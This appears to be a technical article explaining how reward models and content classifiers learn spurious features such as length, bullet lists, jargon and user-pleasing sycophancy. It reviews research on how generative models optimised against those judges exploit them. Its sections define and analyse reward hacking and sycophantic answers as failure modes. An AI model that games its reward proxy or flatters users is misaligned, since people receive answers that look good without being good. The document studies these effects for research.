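# Spurious features in reward models and content classifiers, and how generative models come to optimise for them

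## Learned judges and the ways a model is optimised against them

A learned judge is a trained model whose score developers use to train another model or to select or steer its output. Reward models estimate how much a person would like a response. Toxicity and safety classifiers estimate the chance that a text or picture belongs to an unwanted class. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for whatever picks the actions, which here are pieces of text or pictures.

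Developers use judges because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A program could check an answer about who is president, but it has nothing to check the poems against. People can pick the poem they prefer, but they are slow and expensive, and a training run needs a score for every response the policy writes. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a model to them, and use that model's scores from then on.

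### What goes into a judge and what comes out

A reward model is a judge that gives each response a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Annotators often rank more than two responses at a time, and the ranking is then broken down into pairs. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

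Getting from pairs to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and r the reward model's score. Equal scores give a 50% chance that y_c is preferred, a one-point lead for y_c gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. A probability suits the data better than a hard rule because annotators disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

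Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected one scores higher. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change it, and a score of zero has no special meaning. The loss also doesn't account for why a response was preferred. A reward model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, such as accuracy or typography.

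The same method works for images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the main family of image generators, begins its explanation of preference training with the same single score and logistic loss. A newer kind of reward model writes a critique before giving a verdict, though *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) says most conventional reward models still go directly to a score or a preference. Once the written verdict is converted to a number, a policy can be optimised against it like any other score, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states its theory for any single-number score, whether or not a critique came first.

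A content classifier starts from different data. Developers give it single examples, each with a label such as toxic or harmless, and it outputs the probability p that a new item belongs to the class. With c equal to 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, the standard loss for one example is

$$-\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big]$$

A guard model, such as Lambert's examples Llama Guard and WildGuard, is a content classifier that screens a language model's prompts or responses for harm. It outputs a probability, so a developer can block everything above a chosen threshold, which doesn't work with a reward model because its scores have no fixed scale. The two kinds of model can also learn different shortcuts because their training data differs. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's topic mostly cancels out. A classifier is trained to separate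 examples across its whole dataset, so if the toxic ones tend to be about certain subjects, it can use the subject as a cue.

The judge is often smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's policies had up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while its reward models all had 6 billion. The smaller reward models saved computing power, and training a 175-billion-parameter one had sometimes proved unstable. Lamparth and colleagues instead used a larger judge, training a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

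Making a reward model's training data broad is harder than making it large. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, in a dataset that was over 96% English, and about 40 contractors supplied the labels. The policy started from a model trained on a broad range of internet text, so it could write many things that no contractor had ranked.

### Four routes from a score to a model's behaviour

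The simplest use of a judge is to filter training data. A developer can run a toxicity classifier over a collection of documents and drop whatever it flags. A developer can also have the policy generate several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model, and train the policy further on the highest-ranked ones. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. A reward model can also label preference data in place of annotators. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used reward models to score five responses per prompt, then labelled the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

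They trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* to avoid the need for a separate reward model. The method adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy itself becomes an implicit reward model under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can still learn misleading patterns in the pairs.

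Best-of-n applies the judge after training: draw n responses, keep the one with the highest score, discard the rest. The policy's parameters never change. The pressure has a ceiling, since no response can become more than n times as likely as it was before. (Terminology is loose here. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n, while Lambert keeps the term for the version with further training.)

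In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each update builds on the last, so a long run can move the policy far from its starting point. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of the reference policy, the policy before optimisation.

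The last way to optimise against a judge is to use its gradient. A neural network is differentiable, so calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest. An image generator that builds a picture in many small steps can adjust the picture in that direction at each step, a technique called classifier guidance. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by small amounts, which is why, as Rafailov and colleagues note, developers typically turn to reinforcement learning. PPLM gets around this by adjusting a language model's internal activations instead of its words. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) groups PPLM with filtering as a method applied at generation time. A gradient gives far more information about a judge than a ranking does, because it shows how to change every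 pixel to raise the score, while best-of-n only identifies the highest-scoring of n pictures.

### The objective with a KL penalty, and its solution

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known ideal end point. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The goal is to find the policy π whose responses y to prompts x maximise the average score r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy π_ref. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies match, and large when the new policy often writes responses that the reference policy almost never would. β sets how much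 extra score is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy.

With no penalty, the best policy would give its single top-scoring response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a flawless reward. With the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

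The derivation starts by dividing the objective by −β, which gives a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. This average equals the divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus a constant that doesn't depend on π. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical.

The term π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the response before optimisation, and the exponential multiplies it by a factor that depends on the response's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

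Small score differences can change a policy's output substantially. Suppose a policy can give two equally good versions of an answer, and the reward model scores the one with bullet points 0.5 higher. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the bulleted version by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 148, so a version that the reference policy wrote 1% of the time now appears 60% of the time. At β = 0.5 the factor is 2.7 and the share stays under 3%.

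The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two reward models can therefore produce different policies even if they rank every pair of responses identically. Papers differ in their convention for β. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a larger β means stronger optimisation, the reverse of the convention here.

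Real training only approximates this solution. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution can be wrong, or the algorithm can fail to reach it. A quirk in the judge is part of the target, so a better algorithm reproduces the quirk more faithfully.

### Spurious features and what they are not

A spurious feature is a property that predicts the judge's training labels but is not what those labels were meant to measure. For example, a reward model might add half a point for bullet lists. In its training pairs, lists may well have appeared more often in the better-organised answers, so the bonus made its predictions more accurate. But the labels were meant to record helpfulness, and adding a list to a bad answer also raises its score by half a point.

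Shinoda and colleagues give an example of two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, has bold text and includes an invented "autumn hormone"; the other is short and correct. A public reward model scored the wrong answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under Bradley–Terry, that margin amounts to just a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer. But best-of-n and automatic labelling use only the order of the scores, so both would pick the wrong answer.

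Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the true reward, on average, doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. The definition is relative to a particular collection of prompts and responses, so bullet points may matter in a set of packing lists and be spurious in a set of condolence letters.

People often confuse three situations that call for different responses. In the first, annotators really do like the feature. Lambert argues that style affects how well people take in information, and a nervous speaker asking for help may be better served by a warm reply than a blunt one. A judge that rewards warmth because annotators value it has measured their preferences correctly. If the resulting policy is too gushing, the developers asked the wrong people or the wrong question, and a more accurate judge would not help.

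Strictly, a spurious feature is one that accompanies quality without contributing to it. Longer answers often contain more information, for example, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. One way to check for this is to compare the scores of a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. If padding that adds no information raises the score, the judge is rewarding length.

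A judge's score can also be unreliable when the input is far from anything in the judge's training data, because the score is then an extrapolation. Lambert's example is a policy that repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) because some accident of training gave them high scores. Annotators never liked this repetition, and it never accompanied good answers.

The KL penalty guards much better against inputs far from the reward model's training data than against features that merely accompany quality. Rafailov and colleagues justify it partly by saying that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. The penalty is large for strings of rare tokens, because the reference policy almost never writes them, but small for bullet points. If the reference policy already uses bullet points in 30% of its answers, a policy that writes only those answers, in the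 same proportions as before, has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence at n = 8, by Gao and colleagues' formula, log n − (n−1)/n.

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a policy towards responses that the judge scores highly but that are not correspondingly good by the standard the judge is meant to approximate. The policy need not intend this; it is enough that the score and the standard differ and that optimisation is strong enough to exploit the difference.

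*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names spurious correlations in the training data as a primary cause, including correlations with length, formatting cues and agreement with the user. A judge with this flaw can look sound until a model is optimised against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible outputs. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the generator produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a spurious component gives the worst output the highest score. The error rarely shows in ordinary use because the generator seldom produces that output, but under the exponential formula, strong enough optimisation makes it the most common one.

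## How a judge comes to reward a feature that does not matter

A reward model can come to reward length even when no annotator cares about length. It is enough that better answers in the training data tend to be longer and that the model measures quality imperfectly. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out the statistics for a model simple enough to solve on paper. Its conclusion that the problem arises under almost any conditions is too strong, but its algebra shows where the problem comes from.

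### Preference learning as regression

Suppose a list of numbers φ describes each response, for example its quality and its length, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. Training sets the weights θ. Let Δφ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with feature differences as its inputs. Setting β to 1 gives the usual reward-model loss. In direct preference optimization, β is the strength of the KL penalty and θ is the change in weights from the reference policy, so the same algebra applies to both.

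At each step of gradient descent, every pair pushes the weights along its own Δφ, in proportion to 1 − σ(βθ·Δφ), the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. At the start θ is zero, so this probability is one half for every pair and the average push is (β/2)μ, where μ is the mean of Δφ. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length starts growing at the first step. That step treats length and quality the same way, changing each weight in proportion to the feature's mean difference.

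As the weights grow, the model gets more pairs right and the push weakens. For small score differences the logistic curve is nearly straight, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, and the gradient of the average loss becomes

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

The diagonal of the matrix Σ records how much each feature differs between the two responses in a pair. The other entries record how far the features move together. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

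$$\theta^* = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The straight-line approximation is good while βθ·Δφ stays between about −1 and 1, where its error is below 0.02.

### Two channels with opposite signs

With just two features the formula is short enough to read. Let v_q and v_ℓ be the diagonal entries of Σ for quality and length, and c the entry that links them. The weight on length is

$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{v_q\,\mu_\ell - c\,\mu_q}{v_q v_\ell - c^2}$$

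Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean spurious bias, which is nonzero whenever chosen responses are longer on average, even if length and quality are unrelated. They call the second term correlation leakage, because weight that should go to quality goes to length instead. This term is nonzero whenever length and quality are correlated, even if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length.

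When longer answers tend to be better, leakage on its own gives length a negative weight. If longer answers are usually better but annotators don't favour them on average, the annotators must be marking long answers down, and the negative weight reflects this.

By the theorem, if either μ_ℓ or c is non-zero, the weight on length is "generically" non-zero. This means the weight is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly, which has zero probability when μ and Σ are drawn at random.

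More data doesn't help. As the number of pairs grows, the fitted weights close in on θ*, and if θ* includes a weight on length, they close in on that too. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into an estimation part, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift part, which doesn't shrink at all. To a first approximation, the change in the training objective at deployment is

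$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\cdot\big(\mu_s^{\text{deployment}} - \mu_s^{\text{training}}\big)$$

where s marks the spurious features and the quality differences stay as they were. If longer answers go on being better by the same amount, the weight on length does no harm. It does harm when the link weakens or reverses.

### The exact cancellation is not a freak case

The set of exceptions may be small, but it includes the standard model of preference data. Suppose annotators choose according to a Bradley–Terry model that depends only on quality, and the reward model can measure quality exactly. The reward model can then learn the true rule, which gives length zero weight. Minimising the logistic loss is maximum likelihood estimation, so with enough data it finds this rule, however strongly length correlates with quality.

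The linear formula gives the same result. If annotators give quality a weight w, and β is 1, the mean differences are μ_q = w·v_q/2 and μ_ℓ = w·c/2, and substituting them makes the numerator zero. Chosen answers are longer, but only by as much as their higher quality implies. The theorem treats μ and Σ as free to vary independently, but under this labelling rule μ depends on Σ.

A small example, invented for illustration and not taken from the paper, shows how the cancellation works and how it fails. Let β = 1, let quality and length differences both have variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.5. (For simplicity, Σ holds these values directly.)

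| Case | Mean difference (quality, length) | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased labels, exact quality | 0.4, 0.2 | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Slight taste for length | 0.4, 0.3 | +0.80 | −0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Unbiased labels, noisy quality | 0.4, 0.2 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

If annotators slightly prefer longer responses, the reward model accurately learns the weight they give to length, so rewarding length is a mistake only when judged against quality. Moya and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that human preferences do not change when a spurious feature changes while quality stays fixed.

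The noisy case is more troubling because the annotators do nothing wrong. The labels are the same as in the unbiased case, but the reward model measures quality with random error, which raises the variance of the measure from 1 to 2. Length now carries information about true quality that the noisy measure misses, so using length improves the predictions. The model gives a unit of length two thirds as much weight as a unit of measured quality. If the measure of quality became pure noise, the weight on length would rise to 0.4, the same as if length were the only feature.

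Now suppose longer answers tend to be slightly worse at deployment, so the mean length difference is −0.2 instead of 0.2. In the noisy case, the better answer's average lead in score falls by half, from 0.18 to 0.09. Collecting more pairs with the same noisy measure would not change either figure.

Moya and colleagues set cancellation aside in their proof as a measure-zero case. Elsewhere they say that their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry annotators, only statistics of feature differences. That is true of the algebra, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Bradley–Terry annotators who judge quality alone produce exactly the statistics that cancel. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, go further and write that preference training makes an AI care about every feature that correlates with true value in training,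 even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. They assume that the AI's values are a weighted sum of features, that no spurious feature correlates perfectly with the features that determine true value, and that the weights change little during training.

The stronger claim doesn't follow from those assumptions without some further condition, such as imperfect measurement. If average length rises linearly with quality, the linear formula gives length zero weight under any labelling rule that depends only on quality, including one that never errs.

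One commenter on the post described a dataset in which annotators label answers by how good they look at a glance, which correlates at 0.8 with how good they are. A model trained on those labels would put nearly all its weight on looking good, because nothing predicts the labels better. The authors agreed. This is a more extreme version of the taste-for-length case, and explaining it doesn't require a theorem about leakage.

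### What breaks the cancellation in practice

A real reward model must judge quality from the text alone, including whether a proof is valid or a date is right. It will often get this wrong, but it can count paragraphs almost perfectly. So the noisy case in the table is probably the normal one, and the paper's practical warning still holds, though for a somewhat different reason from the one in the theorem.

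Whether more data would help depends on where the error in measured quality comes from. If it comes from the inputs themselves, extra training pairs won't reduce it. If it comes from a model that hasn't yet learned to recognise good reasoning, extra pairs or a more capable base model could reduce it, and so reduce the weight the model gives to length. The linear theory doesn't cover the second case, because its features are fixed before training starts.

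Limits on the weights have an effect like noise. A penalty on large weights adds a constant to each diagonal entry of Σ, just as random error adds to the entry for quality. Stopping training early can also leave some weight on length. In the unbiased case from the table, gradient descent from zero first raises the weight on length to about 0.15, by which point the weight on quality is 0.49. The weight on length then falls back towards zero. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have a judge that rewards length, even though a longer run on the same pairs would have removed that weight.

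Sometimes the data can't separate a spurious feature from a genuine one. Moya and colleagues give a toy problem with five items in which the two features always take the same value. It is impossible to tell which one annotators care about from any number of comparisons among those items, and gradient descent starting from zero gives both equal weight. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list causal misidentification, or crediting the wrong feature, among the persistent problems of reward modelling, along with differences in taste between people and confounding by characteristics of the user.

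### The experiments

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on linear models, small neural networks and a language model. The linear models had five quality features and five spurious ones, and the fitted spurious weights matched the formula, though this required a correction for the curve where score differences grew too large for the straight-line approximation. But the simulated annotators in that comparison responded to the spurious features as well as to quality, so the match shows that the formula is accurate, not that unbiased labels lead to spurious weights.

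In a further set of runs, the researchers trained on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps, with 30 random seeds, and varied how they generated the data. When they drew feature differences from a distribution with an arbitrary mean, without modelling annotators, the spurious weights rose to the level the formula predicted. When simulated annotators judged quality alone, and quality correlated with the spurious features, the spurious weights rose past the formula's prediction, then drifted down but ended above it.

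The researchers attribute that ending to score differences outside the range where the approximation holds. A simpler explanation is that training hadn't finished. The linear dynamics produce a rise followed by a slow fall when the final spurious weight is zero.

Another linear test trained on 200 to 50,000 pairs with a spurious correlation of 0.75, then measured accuracy on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the correlation reversed. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on ordinary pairs but levelled off just below chance on reversed ones. The fit included a small penalty on large weights and capped the length of the weight vector at 1. The cap may explain much of the failure, because the labels in the listed settings depend on quality alone, and an unconstrained fit should have done equally well on both sets.

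For the neural networks, the researchers started from a hidden quality score and derived two groups of ten numbers from it, one genuine and one spurious. They added one shortcut number and passed everything through a fixed random network, so that the trained model couldn't distinguish the inputs. The genuine numbers had noise with a scale of 1.0 and the shortcut had noise with a scale of only 0.15, which makes this a severe version of the noisy-quality case.

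The trained networks relied heavily on the shortcut. Their accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. With the correlation reversed, they picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and Thornley and colleagues report that this figure stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. One would expect this when the noise is in the inputs.

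In the language-model test, Moya and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. A hotel's true value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on that value, but in the training data they correlated with it at 0.99. The labels always favoured the hotel with the higher true value.

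| Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spurious features track value, as in training | 92.25% |
| Spurious features unrelated to value | 74.00% |
| Spurious features reversed | 64.20% |

This experiment is the most persuasive because its labels were flawless and the text contained all the relevant facts. The model had to combine price, distance and amenities to judge a hotel, whereas any one of several spurious details predicted the label almost perfectly. The model's 64% accuracy on reversed pairs was still well above chance, so it had learned a good deal about what makes a hotel worth booking. The correlation of 0.99 is also probably far stronger than the one between length and quality in real preference data. Tie training, which adds equally good pairs with random labels, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

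### Why networks prefer the easy feature

Researchers call a model's reliance on spurious features shortcut learning. A related tendency, simplicity bias, is that neural networks favour simple features over complicated ones, even when the simple ones are less reliable. In their review of earlier work on classifiers, Moya and colleagues note that gradient descent tends to fit easier features early, which can leave too little gradient for the model to learn harder ones. This problem is called gradient starvation.

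Under the logistic loss, learning a shortcut can weaken the training signal for other features, an effect called gradient starvation. At the start of training, when the model scores both responses in a pair about equally, the loss gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.5. Once a shortcut puts the chosen response three points ahead, the magnitude for that pair falls to about 0.05. The pair may also contain evidence about sound reasoning, but it now contributes about a tenth as much to learning it. The gradient stays large for pairs where the shortcut favours the rejected response, but there are few of these if the shortcut correlates strongly with the preference labels.

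The scale of a feature inside the network also affects how fast the network learns it. In the linear model, doubling the size of a feature doubles its mean difference, and so doubles the first step in its weight. The weight then multiplies a feature twice as large, so the effect on the score is four times as great. Properties that a pretrained language model already represents strongly, which may well include length or formatting, start with this advantage. Training a linear model for long enough would cancel the effect of scale, but developers often train only briefly, as with the hotel model, which made one pass through its data.

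### A planted correlation does not always do damage

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether strengthening a spurious correlation reliably makes a model worse, by planting artificial patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. The experiments produced 162 trained models, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three training methods: direct preference optimization; supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen answers; and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), another preference-based method.

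Some of the patterns added an irrelevant feature to the correct answers, such as a date or a common word. Others narrowed the data, for instance by making every correct answer in arithmetic problems fall between 1 and 5. Accuracy, averaged over the three model sizes, changed as follows when the share rose from 10% to 90%:

| Planted pattern | Fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
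| Maths: common word in correct answers | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths: answers only from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents: key word in correct answers | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Documents: date in correct answers | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Documents: correct response is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
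| Instructions: tiny vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Two other instruction-following tasks were too hard to be informative, with accuracy near zero for most models at both levels.

Training models to reply "no answer" caused the largest drop. Under supervised fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47% to 7%. Planted words and dates had almost no effect, and models trained with direct preference optimization never lost more than about three points on any task. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no training method is the most robust in every case, and that a higher share of spurious data sometimes does no harm.

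These results are evidence against the claim that a strong spurious correlation must ruin a model, but weaker evidence against the claim that the model learns the correlation. Shuieh and colleagues measured how often answers were correct, and a model can learn to add dates while still answering correctly. The 10% condition was also not a clean baseline, since it already contained the pattern. By contrast, the habit of replying "no answer" lowers the scores because it replaces the correct answer. Reversing the correlation, as in the hotel test, is a more sensitive check because a model that relies on the shortcut then makes wrong choices.

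## Where the misleading correlations in preference data come from

Moya et al. and Shuieh et al. planted the correlations they studied, but in real preference data misleading correlations usually arise by accident. They can come from the people who label the pairs, the way developers assemble a dataset, the language model a reward model is trained from, and the policy that writes the candidate answers. The evidence for these sources ranges from controlled experiments to little more than a count.

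### What annotators choose

Annotators' tastes are an obvious possible source of misleading correlations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for these tastes in Skywork, a collection of preference pairs used to train four open reward models. They studied five features that chatbots tend to overdo: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

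In 2,500 of the training pairs, an answer with list formatting beat one without it 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was one of these features would score answers with lists log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, higher than those without, and answers with jargon 0.18 points higher.

Counts like these can't show whether annotators liked lists or liked good answers that happened to contain lists. So the researchers also built counterfactual pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of the features, then rewrite the result to remove it. They paired the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure turns into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The pairs don't isolate the features perfectly. The researchers'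 own example of a padded answer adds details that the short one lacks, such as exercising for 30 minutes a day, which a reader could reasonably want to know.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with winning the human vote and +0.36 with being chosen by a strong reward model. People mildly disliked these features when they saw them in isolation, while the reward model tended to score them higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but that description omits the opposite signs of the two correlations. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, so they don't describe the labels in the Skywork training set.

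The training labels seem to explain only some of the reward models' biases. Lists had the most lopsided counts, but they were also where reward models and people agreed best, differing on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs. Most of that bias therefore looks like a real human preference that the reward models reproduced correctly. Reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the majority more than half the time. But the training labels favoured jargon only slightly, and for vagueness, length and sycophancy, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as in the fresh human judgments. If annotators had caused the reward models' preference for vagueness, we would expect the training labels to favour it more than the fresh judgments did.

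So the label counts best explain the bias that least needs explaining. Part of the gap may arise because the reward models measure quality imperfectly. The labels are also an imperfect record of anyone's taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human, but Skywork combines several datasets, including OffsetBias, which was built to counteract known biases. The biases towards jargon and vagueness did shrink after retraining on extra pairs in which the jargon-filled or vague answer loses. This shows that labels can reduce a bias, but not that they created it.

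The evidence that annotators are a source of the correlation is more direct for sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found that answers in existing preference data were more likely to win if they matched the user's views. It also found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Bharadwaj's annotators picked the more sycophantic version only about half the time, but they were reading flattery aimed at somebody else, so the two results are compatible.

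The annotator may also be another language model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared formatting in winning and losing answers across several datasets. In votes by visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In a dataset judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The datasets contain different answers, so this is only a loose comparison of the judges. In a more controlled test, where the paired answers were identical except for the bold text, GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5% of the time. Developers who use such a model to label their data pass this bias on to the reward model.

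### Preferences nobody thought to look for

All of these studies tested features that researchers already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the data. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few recurring patterns. They used 32 patterns per dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described the patterns in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

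Across seven datasets, annotators consistently favoured direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Many other preferences reversed between datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix datasets like these, and a reward model trained on the mixture may learn preferences that no group of annotators holds.

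The regression identifies features that predict a vote, but those features may not have caused it. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

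They did test one preference by intervention. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 training pairs that most strongly showed a refusal losing to a harmful answer. After retraining, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear change on the other questions. This is good evidence that the votes caused the reward model to give refusals low scores, though swapping the labels teaches the opposite preference as well as removing the original one. The test also covered only one preference in one dataset.

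### How developers put the pairs together

Annotators can only express a preference about something that differs between the two answers they compare. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, while Community Alignment used one model to write four answers with deliberately different values. As a result, PRISM's pairs differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, and Community Alignment's differ mostly in content. A reward model can therefore learn a good deal about refusals from PRISM, but Community Alignment is better suited to teaching it about the substance of an answer.

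The choice of material can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as small programs, such as a test for whether an answer exceeds 300 words. They kept the patterns that predicted the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. They ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench2 and measured each pattern by its odds ratio. For a pattern that predicts rejection, this is the odds of rejection among answers with the pattern, divided by the odds among answers without it.

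| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Predicts | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |
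| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Maths | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 | 50% |

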